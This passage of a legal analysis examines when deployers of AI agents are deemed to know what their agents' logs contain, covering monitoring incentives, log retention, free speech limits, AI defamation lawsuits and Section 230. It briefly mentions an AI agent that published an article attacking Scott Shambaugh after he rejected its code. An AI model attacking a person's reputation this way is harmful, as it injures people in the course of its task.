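Prodigy's opponents could see the offending posts, but much corporate wrongdoing is hidden, which makes the incentive problem worse. The law professor Jennifer Arlen made this argument in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) and developed it with Reinier Kraakman in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997).

Suppose a securities firm records its brokers' phone calls. Some brokers will stop lying to customers because they might get caught. But the firm is liable for the lies that remain, and the recordings make it easier for the government to prove them. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees break the law if the firm doesn't monitor, and the government detects each offense with a probability of 1/5. If the firm does monitor, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to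 1/2. If the fine for each offense is *F*, the firm expects to pay:

- without monitoring, 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*;
- with monitoring, 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F*, plus the cost of monitoring.

So the firm won't monitor, even though monitoring would prevent two offenses out of five. Raising the fine doesn't help, because it raises both totals in the same proportion. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms might discourage monitoring.

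The problem affects only some precautions. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that make wrongdoing harder, such as locking up a drug warehouse, from measures that make it easier to detect. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has a good reason to buy the lock, which creates no evidence against the company. For an AI agent, a spending cap or a list of approved sellers is like the lock, and a log is like the recordings. A deployer that feared its log would be used against it might therefore rely more on caps, and little would be lost if caps worked as well as logs.

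The argument applies only imperfectly to AI agents. Recording calls deters brokers because they fear losing their jobs, but software has no such fear. An agent's log prevents nothing unless someone or something reads it and acts, yet it still creates evidence, so the perverse effect could be stronger than it was for brokers. On the other hand, a deployer that finds a fault in an agent can often correct it for every future task, whereas firing one dishonest broker does little to stop the next one.

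### A small model of the choice

In a hypothetical case, a company's AI agent has a 30 percent chance of causing a stranger a loss of 100. Monitoring the agent costs 10 and cuts that chance to 6 percent. It therefore reduces the total expected cost to the company and the stranger from 30 to 10 + 0.06 × 100 = 16.

| Rule | Company's cost without monitoring | Company's cost with monitoring | Result |
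| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only human awareness counts | 0 | 10 | No monitoring |
| The company knows what its agent detected | 0 | 10 + 0.06 × 100 = 16 | No monitoring |
| Duty to check | 0.30 × 100 = 30 | 10 | Monitoring |
| The company pays whatever it knew | 0.30 × 100 = 30 | 10 + 0.06 × 100 = 16 | Monitoring |
| The company pays whatever it knew, and pays 400 if the harm was logged and missed | 0.30 × 100 = 30 | 10 + 0.06 × 400 = 34 | No monitoring |

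The first two rows are about claims that require knowledge. The second row assumes that an unmonitored agent detects nothing and that the log contains a sign of every harm the company misses. If the agent would come across the warnings in its ordinary work anyway, the company's cost without monitoring would approach 30, and imputation would work as its supporters hope. The effect of imputation on a purchasing agent's deployer may therefore depend on whether the agent has to read sellers' pages and reviews to do its job.

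The last row shows the outcome critics fear. A jury that sees the warning in the log might add punitive damages, or a court might award copyright damages for willful infringement, which have a maximum five times the ordinary one. In this model, the company stops monitoring once a logged harm costs it more than about 333. With triple damages, monitoring is still slightly cheaper, at an expected cost of 28 compared with 30 without it. With damages of five times the harm, the expected cost with monitoring rises to 40.

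These results depend on how much harm the monitoring prevents. If it prevented 95 percent, it would cost the company only 10 + 0.015 × 400 = 16, even with the higher damages. If it prevented only half, it would cost 70. Companies with the worst tools would therefore gain the most from switching them off, which is a problem if most monitoring tools for agents are still fairly poor.

The model also assumes that every victim sues. If only a third of them found out who had harmed them, going without monitoring would cost the company 10 instead of 30, and even a duty to check would only make it indifferent between monitoring and not monitoring.

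### What companies have done

There don't seem to be any studies of how deployers of AI agents respond to being deemed to know things. The evidence comes from other fields and is mostly indirect.

Patent law is probably the nearest match to the last row of the table. A company can be liable for infringing a US patent it has never heard of, but a court can triple the damages if the infringement was willful. In a 2003 report, the Federal Trade Commission described companies that avoided reading their competitors' patents for fear of triple damages. Critics of deemed knowledge would predict this, but the companies were describing their own behavior at hearings and had an interest in weaker penalties.

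According to *The New York Times*, in 2008, when Google was under legal pressure over competition, it set internal chats to disappear after a day by default and advised employees to be careful about what they wrote. It's hard to know how much of this was about liability and how much was about privacy or tidiness. One company's conduct also doesn't show how common it is to respond by keeping fewer records, and companies that delete records to avoid lawsuits rarely announce it.

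There is better evidence that companies do too much after receiving a complaint. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a text from 1871 through ten internet providers, then sent complaints claiming copyright in it. Seven took it down, although the copyright had expired long before. In 2016 Jennifer Urban and colleagues published a study of takedown requests under US copyright law, most of them sent to Google's search engine, and found that nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. Some services told the researchers that they removed material despite doubts because they could lose their legal protection if they refused. These results support Wilkinson's first prediction but provide little evidence about the second, that services would stop screening.

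Banks over-report for similar reasons. US law requires them to report suspicious transactions, and a bank can pay an enormous fine for missing one but usually pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about 4 percent of its reports, though some of the others may have been useful without the bank being told. The economist Előd Takáts has shown in a theoretical model that higher fines can lead banks to file so many reports that investigators learn less.

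Diamantis has the same worry about counting everything employees know against their company. The company would have to collect and process it all, and past some point another dollar spent on this would prevent less than a dollar of harm. He notes that JPMorgan has three times as many compliance officers as the FBI has agents. Deployers who had to answer for every automated flag might refuse harmless purchases and block truthful posts.

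The evidence on rewarding companies for monitoring is disappointing. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission began offering lower fines to convicted companies that had good compliance programs, reported their own crimes or cooperated. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, cites a finding that crimes at publicly traded companies lasted as long after the change as before, which suggests that companies weren't catching them sooner. The finding is suggestive at best, because the length of a crime is only a rough measure of how closely a company monitors. Arlen blames the size of the reductions, which in percentage terms are smallest for large companies whose managers were involved, where the government most needs help.

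### Making it worthwhile to keep a log

A government can require deployers to keep logs, as the EU will for high-risk systems. A deployer that must keep a log gains nothing by ignoring it. In the model, a company that doesn't read its compulsory log expects to pay 0.30 × 400 = 120, compared with 34 if it monitors.

The minimum period for keeping an agent's log needs to be long enough for victims to use it. The EU's six months is shorter than the time people usually have to sue, which is one year for defamation in New York and three years for copyright infringement under federal law. Longer periods add little to storage costs but reduce privacy, since the log may contain the user's emails and purchases. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the log of payments and publications for several years and delete the rest sooner.

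Companies can also evade these rules. US brokerage firms must keep their business communications for at least three years, but for a long time many employees discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones. JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid $200 million in penalties for this in 2021, and dozens of other firms have paid since. The AI equivalent would be an employee running a work task through a personal agent.

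Arlen's main remedy is to give companies credit for monitoring. If a company that monitors properly owes nothing for the wrongs it misses, detecting wrongs no longer costs it anything. But, as under any negligence rule, the company would be too willing to use risky agents, and courts would have to decide what counts as proper monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer high penalties that courts reduce, but don't eliminate, for companies that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced penalty would equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If each wrong causes 100 in harm and the government detects half of them, the company would pay 200 for each wrong detected.

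For AI agents, a civil court could apply a simpler rule and award only ordinary damages against a deployer that reviewed its log sensibly but missed a warning. In the model, this returns the company's cost of monitoring to 16. The deployer would also need to be fairly confident of getting the reduction. Arlen criticizes the sentencing rules partly because companies can't tell in advance how much credit they will receive.

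By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some version of a privilege that stopped opponents from using a company's environmental audits as evidence. Arlen and Kraakman thought these privileges gave companies too little incentive to monitor, investigate and report. A similar privilege for AI logs would remove the reason to delete them, but it could also take away the victim's only evidence.

The third design deals with missing records. Under an adverse inference, a court assumes, or lets a jury assume, that lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, the judge told the jurors in 2023 that they could draw this inference from Google's deleted chats, and Epic won. If courts assumed that every missing log had contained a warning, keeping no log would cost the company in the model 120 instead of 30.

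The existing American rule is much narrower. Since 2015, federal courts have been able to draw this inference from lost electronic records only if a party had a duty to preserve them, normally because it expected a lawsuit, and intended to deprive its opponent of them. A retailer that never switched its log on, or that routinely deletes it every week, usually avoids the inference. Yao's proposal to presume the worst against whoever controlled the logging would cover many of these cases. A statute requiring logs would too, if it also specified what courts should infer when a log is missing.

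Whether to infer that a missing log contained a warning should probably depend on who the deployer is. A large retailer that switches off logging for an agent with a payment card has made a business decision, and it is fair to assume that the log would have contained a warning. A hobbyist may lose a log by reinstalling a laptop's operating system, and the same assumption would punish an accident. But the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in an article should not be able to benefit from deleting the records after the article became notorious. Under the existing rule, Shambaugh would have to identify the operator and then prove that the operator deleted the records to keep them out of court.

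## How far free speech law allows deemed knowledge of content

A legislature is largely free to hold a deployer liable as if it knew everything in its records when the harm is a bad loan or a spoiled shipment. When the harm consists of words or pictures, American courts may refuse to enforce such a rule, because people who can be liable for whatever they carry will carry less, and much of what they drop will be lawful.

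### The bookseller who had not read the book

In 1956 a Los Angeles court sentenced Eleazer Smith, a bookseller, to 30 days in jail for selling the pulp novel *Sweeter Than Life*. He had never read it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article on *Smith v. California*. The city made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookstore, and the California courts had decided that a bookseller's ignorance of its contents was no defense.

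In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed a bookseller's conviction. Justice William Brennan accepted that the Constitution does not protect obscene books, but he worried about the effect on lawful ones. A bookseller who can be jailed for any book on his shelves will sell only those he has inspected, and his customers will lose access to the rest. If he needs ten hours to read a book, a stock of 5,000 titles would take him 25 years of full-time reading. Brennan quoted a New Zealand case in which the court had thought it unreasonable to demand "so near an approach to omniscience".

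Food sellers already faced strict liability, and Brennan did not object to that. If a grocer stops selling cheese he hasn't tested, the public has less cheese to buy, but the Constitution doesn't protect that supply.

California argued that booksellers would lie about what they had read. Brennan replied that prosecutors could prove knowledge from the circumstances, without a witness who saw the bookseller read the book. He declined to decide whether a state could sometimes require a bookseller to investigate, the question most relevant to a duty to check. Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result but thought the reasoning gave booksellers very little protection, because a city could bring back its censorship by adding a few words about knowledge to the ordinance.

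Software weakens Brennan's argument, since a deployer can have a program read every post in seconds. But the program makes mistakes. The filter in the earlier example flagged roughly a hundred harmless posts for each harmful one. A company that feared heavy liability and didn't want to pay someone to review the flagged posts would delete them all. Readers would lose the harmless posts too, so the argument doesn't depend on whether an AI agent has any right to speak. Courts haven't settled whether AI output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does.

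### What the defendant must know about the content

*Smith* established that a bookseller must know something to be liable, and later cases specified how much. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the Court upheld the convictions of people who had mailed about 55,000 copies of an obscene brochure advertising an illustrated edition of a government report on pornography. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants knew what the brochure contained and what sort of material it was, but not that they knew it was legally obscene. So a deployer who has read a post can't escape liability by misjudging the law, but one who never saw the post doesn't have the knowledge that *Hamling* requires.

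In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), a video dealer had sold an undercover officer 49 tapes that the actress Traci Lords made before she turned 18. The federal statute punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped or received such a tape, and its most natural reading required only that the person know they were shipping or receiving a tape. Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out that this reading would make criminals of a druggist who returns a roll of developed film without looking at it and a tenant who stores the previous tenant's unopened mail. The Court therefore read the statute to require knowledge that the material was sexually explicit and that the performer was a minor, partly because a law that did not require knowledge of the performer's age would raise serious constitutional doubts.

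A company whose agent has downloaded a folder that nobody has opened is in much the same position as Rehnquist's tenant. Rehnquist thought the makers of such films were different, because they meet the performers and can ask their age. That is some reason to expect more of a deployer that has an agent produce content than of one that merely passes it along.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a local singer, and Colorado convicted him on the basis that a reasonable person would find them threatening. *Elonis*, eight years earlier, had rejected a similar standard, but only in interpreting one federal statute. The Court held that the First Amendment requires at least recklessness, so the speaker must have consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the messages as threats of violence. Justice Elena Kagan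 reasoned that people who are unsure which speech is punishable will avoid some lawful speech too. She did not require more than recklessness because a stricter test would let too many real threats go unpunished. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought an objective test was enough.

If an agent sends a threat, its operator can't be convicted just because a reasonable person would have foreseen it. But an operator who knows that the agent has threatened people before and leaves it running could be convicted.

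### Publisher or distributor

American defamation law also limits deemed knowledge. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue have had to prove "actual malice", and the Court soon extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a defendant is reckless if they had serious doubts about the truth, and failing to investigate is not enough. Deliberately avoiding the truth can be enough, as in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), where a newspaper lost after it failed to interview the witness most likely to know the facts and didn't listen to tapes it had asked for.

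Private people who sue for defamation have less to prove. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court let each state choose its own standard for these suits, as long as it doesn't impose liability without fault. Most states chose negligence. The Court has since loosened the constitutional limits on defamation suits over purely private matters, and it's unsettled whether a state could return to strict liability for those.

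These rules apply to publishers, such as newspapers. Distributors, such as newsstands and bookstores, get the more lenient rule under which CompuServe won.

A company that deploys an agent should count as the publisher of the agent's posts, even if the agent writes a thousand a day and the company can no more read them all than the bookseller in Smith v. California could read his stock. The company might say this makes it a distributor, but the distributor's rule makes sense because somebody else wrote the book and the victim can sue that person. Nobody else is in that position with an agent's post, since the agent can't be sued and the model's developer has probably never heard of the victim. The company also gives the agent its topics and instructions, which a bookstore doesn't do for its authors, so it is more like a newspaper that prints its staff's work without reading it.

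In the United States, deemed knowledge of content exposes the deployer to less liability than one might expect, since a private victim still has to prove negligence. English law is harsher because an author or publisher can be liable without fault, subject to defenses such as truth and reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest. However, English claimants must show serious harm to their reputation. Tedone (2026) notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that this may be difficult if the only reader didn't believe the statement.

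### Whose state of mind counts when nobody read the text

The best answer is in *Sullivan* itself. The *Times* had printed an advertisement by civil rights supporters that contained several errors. News stories in the paper's own files showed that some of the claims were wrong, but the staff who accepted the advertisement hadn't checked the files. The Court held that having the stories on file didn't mean the *Times* knew the claims were false. Actual malice had to be "brought home" to the people at the paper who were responsible for the advertisement.

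An AI agent's log is also a file, and usually fewer people read it than read a newspaper's archive. So where the Constitution requires actual malice, *Sullivan* seems to rule out treating a company as knowing whatever is on its servers, which Diamantis would sometimes do. It also rules out combining what separate departments knew.

Free speech law is more likely to allow imputation. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a reporter described a widow's mood in a feature that falsely implied he had met her. She sued for being portrayed in a false light, and the trial judge told the jury that she had to prove knowing or reckless falsehood. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the newspaper as well as the reporter, although there was no evidence that anyone else there had known of the falsehood. So the First Amendment allows an employer to be held liable when only the employee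 at fault knew. It is harder to say whether the same rule applies when an AI agent takes the reporter's place, for instance if its working text shows that it found no support for an accusation and included it anyway.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog run by the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that the relevant state of mind is the company's, not the AI's. *Sullivan* also suggests this, since it refers to the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication. But a court could impute the agent's knowledge to the company only for accusations that the agent had itself marked as baseless. Fear of liability under that rule would not lead anyone to withhold valuable speech, so it would do little damage to free speech, but no court seems to have adopted it.

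Without deemed knowledge, the victim has to rely on what humans did before and after the agent wrote the text. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may ask whether a company was reckless in building or deploying a model likely to make false statements, or in failing to correct them after notice. Recklessness in deployment is hard to prove because knowing that a model sometimes invents things does not amount to seriously doubting a particular sentence. Notice is a more promising basis for a claim, and most of the current lawsuits rely on it.

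### The lawsuits over AI statements

So far, most of the American suits have been against the companies that build and run the AI, not people who set an agent to work.

| Case | What the AI allegedly invented | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | A radio host faced accusations of embezzlement. | OpenAI won in May 2025. |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | A solar company had settled a deceptive-sales lawsuit with the state attorney general. | A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that Google had asked too late to leave state court. |
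| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | A conservative activist had a criminal record, and women had accused him of sexual assault. | The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. |
| *Keene v. Google*, federal court in Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence for murder. | Part of the case survived in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October. |

In *Walters*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and got a false story about the radio host Mark Walters. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that OpenAI won partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and partly because the journalist admitted he hadn't believed the story. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court also treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors as showing that the company was neither negligent nor malicious.

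Those warnings would help a deployer much less. A chatbot user sees the warning and knows that a machine is answering, but someone who finds an article on a blog may see no warning and not know that a machine wrote it. Some readers believed the article about Scott Shambaugh. Even the warnings on AI products don't always work. A Munich court rejected Google's argument that people know not to trust AI blindly, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. In *Keene*, Google has argued that ordinary users wouldn't take its AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026), and the judge has left open whether a disclaimer appeared at all.

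The most useful opinion on knowledge is the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robby Starbuck sued over 22 statements that Google's AI made between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Google's legal department had received letters from him on July 31 and August 12. Judge Adams followed *Sullivan* and said Starbuck would have to prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication. But she thought it possible that the letters had listed the same falsehoods and had reached people who could have stopped the statements but did nothing. She wasn't convinced that those individuals excluded the legal department, given that running an AI product is a team effort.

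Starbuck also relied on the AI's statement that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people its executives disliked. The judge called this theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before either side had gathered evidence, because Delaware law requires only that a claim be conceivable at this stage. Language models often give unreliable accounts of how their developers built them, and the theory is unlikely to survive a trial, where Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence.

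A complaint about one false statement doesn't give a company knowledge that the next is false, and this is a real problem with AI, which can invent a new accusation every day. James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says he complained in May 2025 that Google was describing him as serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his unproven allegations that Google's AI repeated the claim in June 2026 and called him a former drug "kingpin" in September. His complaints are good evidence that Google knew the life sentence claim was false, but weak evidence that anyone there doubted the "kingpin" claim. Still, a company that receives repeated complaints about the same man could reasonably block its AI from discussing his criminal record until someone has checked it.

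*Wolf River* may be the closest to an ordinary deployer's case, because a local solar contractor has a fair chance of counting as a private figure, who would have to prove only negligence. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company noticed the problem when customers canceled contracts. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the company's estimate of $24.7 million in damages in 2024.

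### Section 230 and the agent's own words

Section 230 protects the users of online services as well as the companies that run them, but only for information that came from "another information content provider". Someone counts as a content provider if they are responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. GitHub is therefore probably protected if an agent uses it to host a defamatory blog. The deployer's protection depends on whether the agent's words came from somebody else.

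Supporters of protection argue that a language model responds to a user's request by rearranging text that other people wrote, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. Brown (2026) warns in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* that excluding generative AI from protection could hold back innovation and cut people off from useful tools. Courts have protected people who forward someone else's email or repost someone else's article, so a deployer could also argue that the developer's model wrote the post and they only passed it on.

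Opponents reply that the invented accusation didn't exist until the model wrote it, so it can't have come from anyone else. Eugene Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer take this side in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). So does Starbuck's lawyer in the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* (2026), though representing Starbuck gives that lawyer an interest in the argument. The forwarding argument also fails for most deployers, because a person who sets the agent's goal, writes its character file and gives it a blog is at least partly responsible for developing what it publishes.

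No appeals court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that an AI wrote. In *Bouck*, a suit against Meta over fraudulent advertisements, a trial court allowed the claim that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of the content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the ruling came at the dismissal stage and binds no other court. Google didn't raise Section 230 when it moved to dismiss *Starbuck*, although winning on that ground would have ended the case. A deployer would be unwise to rely on the statute, which in any case doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecution or copyright claims.

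### Receiving and keeping unlawful material

The problem in *Smith* is weaker when content is being bought, because if a retailer avoids doubtful sellers, their pictures remain available to everyone else. The limits on buyers' deemed knowledge come mostly from the wording of statutes.

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly receive or possess sexual images of children. After *X-Citement Video*, a person must know that they have the files and what kind of thing the files show. States have slightly more room, since in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Supreme Court accepted recklessness for a state law against possession. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), a man's browser had automatically saved thousands of illegal images in a hidden folder. The Ninth Circuit held that he didn't possess those images if he didn't know about the saved files and had no access to or control over them, although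 he was guilty over others he had downloaded. An agent's working folder that its deployer has never opened is quite similar, except that the deployer can usually open it with one click.

The American limits aren't universal, and English law demands more of the possessor. A person accused of possessing such an image has a defense if they prove that they had not seen it and neither knew nor had "any cause to suspect" what it was. A court might treat a warning in the buyer's own log as cause to suspect. Although the statute is criminal, it comes close to imposing a duty to check.

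The law treats stolen data similarly. Under US trade secrets law, prosecutors must prove that a buyer knew the information was stolen, while an owner who sues need only show that the buyer had reason to know. In the UK, it is an offense to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organization that controls it. Keeping the data afterward can be a separate offense.

A buyer who unknowingly received an illegal image isn't guilty of receiving it, but can be guilty of possession if they keep it after discovering what it is. Federal law has a narrow defense for people who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. A retailer that found forty couldn't use it. The safest course is to stop the agent, isolate the files without copying or circulating them, and call a lawyer and the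 police before deleting anything. The Justice Department gave similar advice in 2020 to security researchers who buy stolen data to look for their clients' records. It said they should set aside anything belonging to other people and tell the owner or law enforcement.

The best-known example of automated collection is LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to images that a German nonprofit compiled from the web for training AI. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries it suspected were child sexual abuse material, and outside experts confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION's own software had scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and the researchers began with the high scores. The warnings were already in LAION's records, like the retailer's unread note. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version the next year. Nobody seems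 to have been charged, as one would expect if prosecutors must prove that a human knew about particular images.

Online service providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it, but the same statute doesn't require them to search for it. Congress also didn't penalize providers for what a search turns up, which would have given them a reason to stay ignorant.

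### European rules on awareness and checking

The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar structure. A company that hosts other people's content isn't liable for illegal content if it doesn't actually know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it does. For damages claims, the company also loses protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. So EU law requires less knowledge for compensation than for punishment. A sufficiently precise complaint counts as giving the host knowledge if a careful company could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content was illegal.

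Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, which serves much the same purpose as *Smith*. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose protection simply because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, which avoids the problem Prodigy faced. But the protection covers information provided by a user of the service, and a company that publishes its own agent's posts has no such user.

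In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the EU's Court of Justice required much more. An unknown person had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian classified site presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the site's operator shared responsibility under data protection law. Before publishing, the operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data, such as details of someone's sex life. It must refuse them unless it has checked that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. The operator can't rely on the hosting protections to avoid these duties.

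A site can't find the sensitive advertisements without screening all of them, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's denial that it had imposed a general duty to monitor. Some sites will probably demand identification from every advertiser or reject anything that looks risky. An American court would probably see the bookseller's problem here too, although *Smith* was a criminal case and *Russmedia* concerns civil responsibility for a limited kind of data.

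*Russmedia* is unfavourable to deployers in the EU whose agents write about named people. If a site that hosts other people's advertisements has to check them, a deployer that publishes its own agent's text about a person's health or sex life can hardly have a weaker duty.

### Removal after notice

The US Take It Down Act of 2025, which created the 48-hour removal rule for intimate images, relies on complaints instead. It covers both real and AI-made images. Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts have had to provide a way to report images published without the consent of the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies of any they remove. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. A separate criminal offense applies only to people who knowingly publish such images.

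Like other rules that depend on complaints, this one encourages excessive removal, because a platform that deletes a lawful picture in good faith is immune. That may be acceptable for intimate images, which have little public value when the person shown objects, but it would not be for criticism of politicians, who could get an article removed by complaining.

The removal duty doesn't apply to a person's own blog. A court could still apply the same idea in a defamation case and treat a deployer as knowing what was in a clear and specific complaint once the deployer has had a few days to look into it. In *Starbuck* the equivalent question is whether the letters reached someone responsible. A deployer that publishes no contact address has made sure that complaints won't reach it, and that ought to count against it where negligence is enough for liability.

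### Which views survive

These limits affect the five views very differently in American cases.

| View | Criminal charges over content | Public figure sues for defamation | Private person sues for defamation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only awareness or deliberate avoidance counts | Survives | Survives, if serious doubts also count | Allowed, but stricter than the Constitution requires |
| The principal knows what its agent detected | Doubtful unless the agent is human | Unsettled, with *Sullivan* against it and *Cantrell* partly for it | Probably allowed as evidence of carelessness |
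| A company knows what its parts know together | Doubtful | Fails | Possible as evidence of a careless system |
| Deployers have a duty to check | Fails for threats, and *Smith* left it open for booksellers | Fails | Survives |
| The principal answers whatever it knew | Fails | Fails | Fails on matters of public concern, otherwise unsettled |

Free speech law leaves the most room for a duty to check when the person defamed is private. Shambaugh was probably a private person when the agent attacked him, since rejecting a piece of code doesn't make someone a public figure, and a publisher can't make him one by defaming him. He could therefore base a claim on the operator's carelessness. A senator defamed by the same agent would have to show that the operator had serious doubts about the article or had avoided learning the truth.

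This contrast can seem arbitrary, since the senator may suffer more and the operator was equally careless. The Court justifies it by saying that public figures have more opportunity to reply and have usually sought attention, and that people need some room for error when they criticize the powerful. An agent that publishes a thousand posts a day that no one has checked gets that room for error without anyone exercising the judgment it was meant to encourage. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to hold AI output to a reasonableness standard would end this advantage, but the Supreme Court would have to accept that actual malice doesn't apply when no human formed a view about the facts.

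Free speech law leaves much more room for the five views in civil claims about buying. Copyright law already imposes strict liability, even on a bookstore that unknowingly sells an infringing book, which is hard to reconcile with *Smith*. The Supreme Court has mostly avoided the conflict by saying that copyright has its own protections for speech, such as fair use and the rule that nobody can own an idea. So the Constitution is unlikely to protect the retailer from having to compensate photographers, or to stop a legislature from making buyers liable for what they should have found out about a seller. If some of the pictures were criminal to possess, though, prosecutors would still have to show that a person at the retailer knew, or at least consciously ran the risk.
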